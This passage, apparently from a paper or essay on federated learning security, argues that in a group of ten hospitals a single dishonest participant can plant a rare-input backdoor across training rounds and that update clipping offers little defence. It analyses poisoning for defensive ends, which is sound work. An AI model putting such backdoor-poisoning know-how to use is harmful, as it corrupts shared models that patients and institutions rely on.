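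The same bound gives a group of ten hospitals much less protection. All ten normally take part in every round, so a single dishonest hospital supplies a tenth of every average and can work on a rare-input backdoor for as long as training lasts. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to make such attacks unlikely. That is plausible, but it relies on trust in the hospitals, and clipping adds little protection against a patient attacker. Cryptographic proofs of the server's work are practical mainly for small groups of organisations like this one, where the bound gives less protection.
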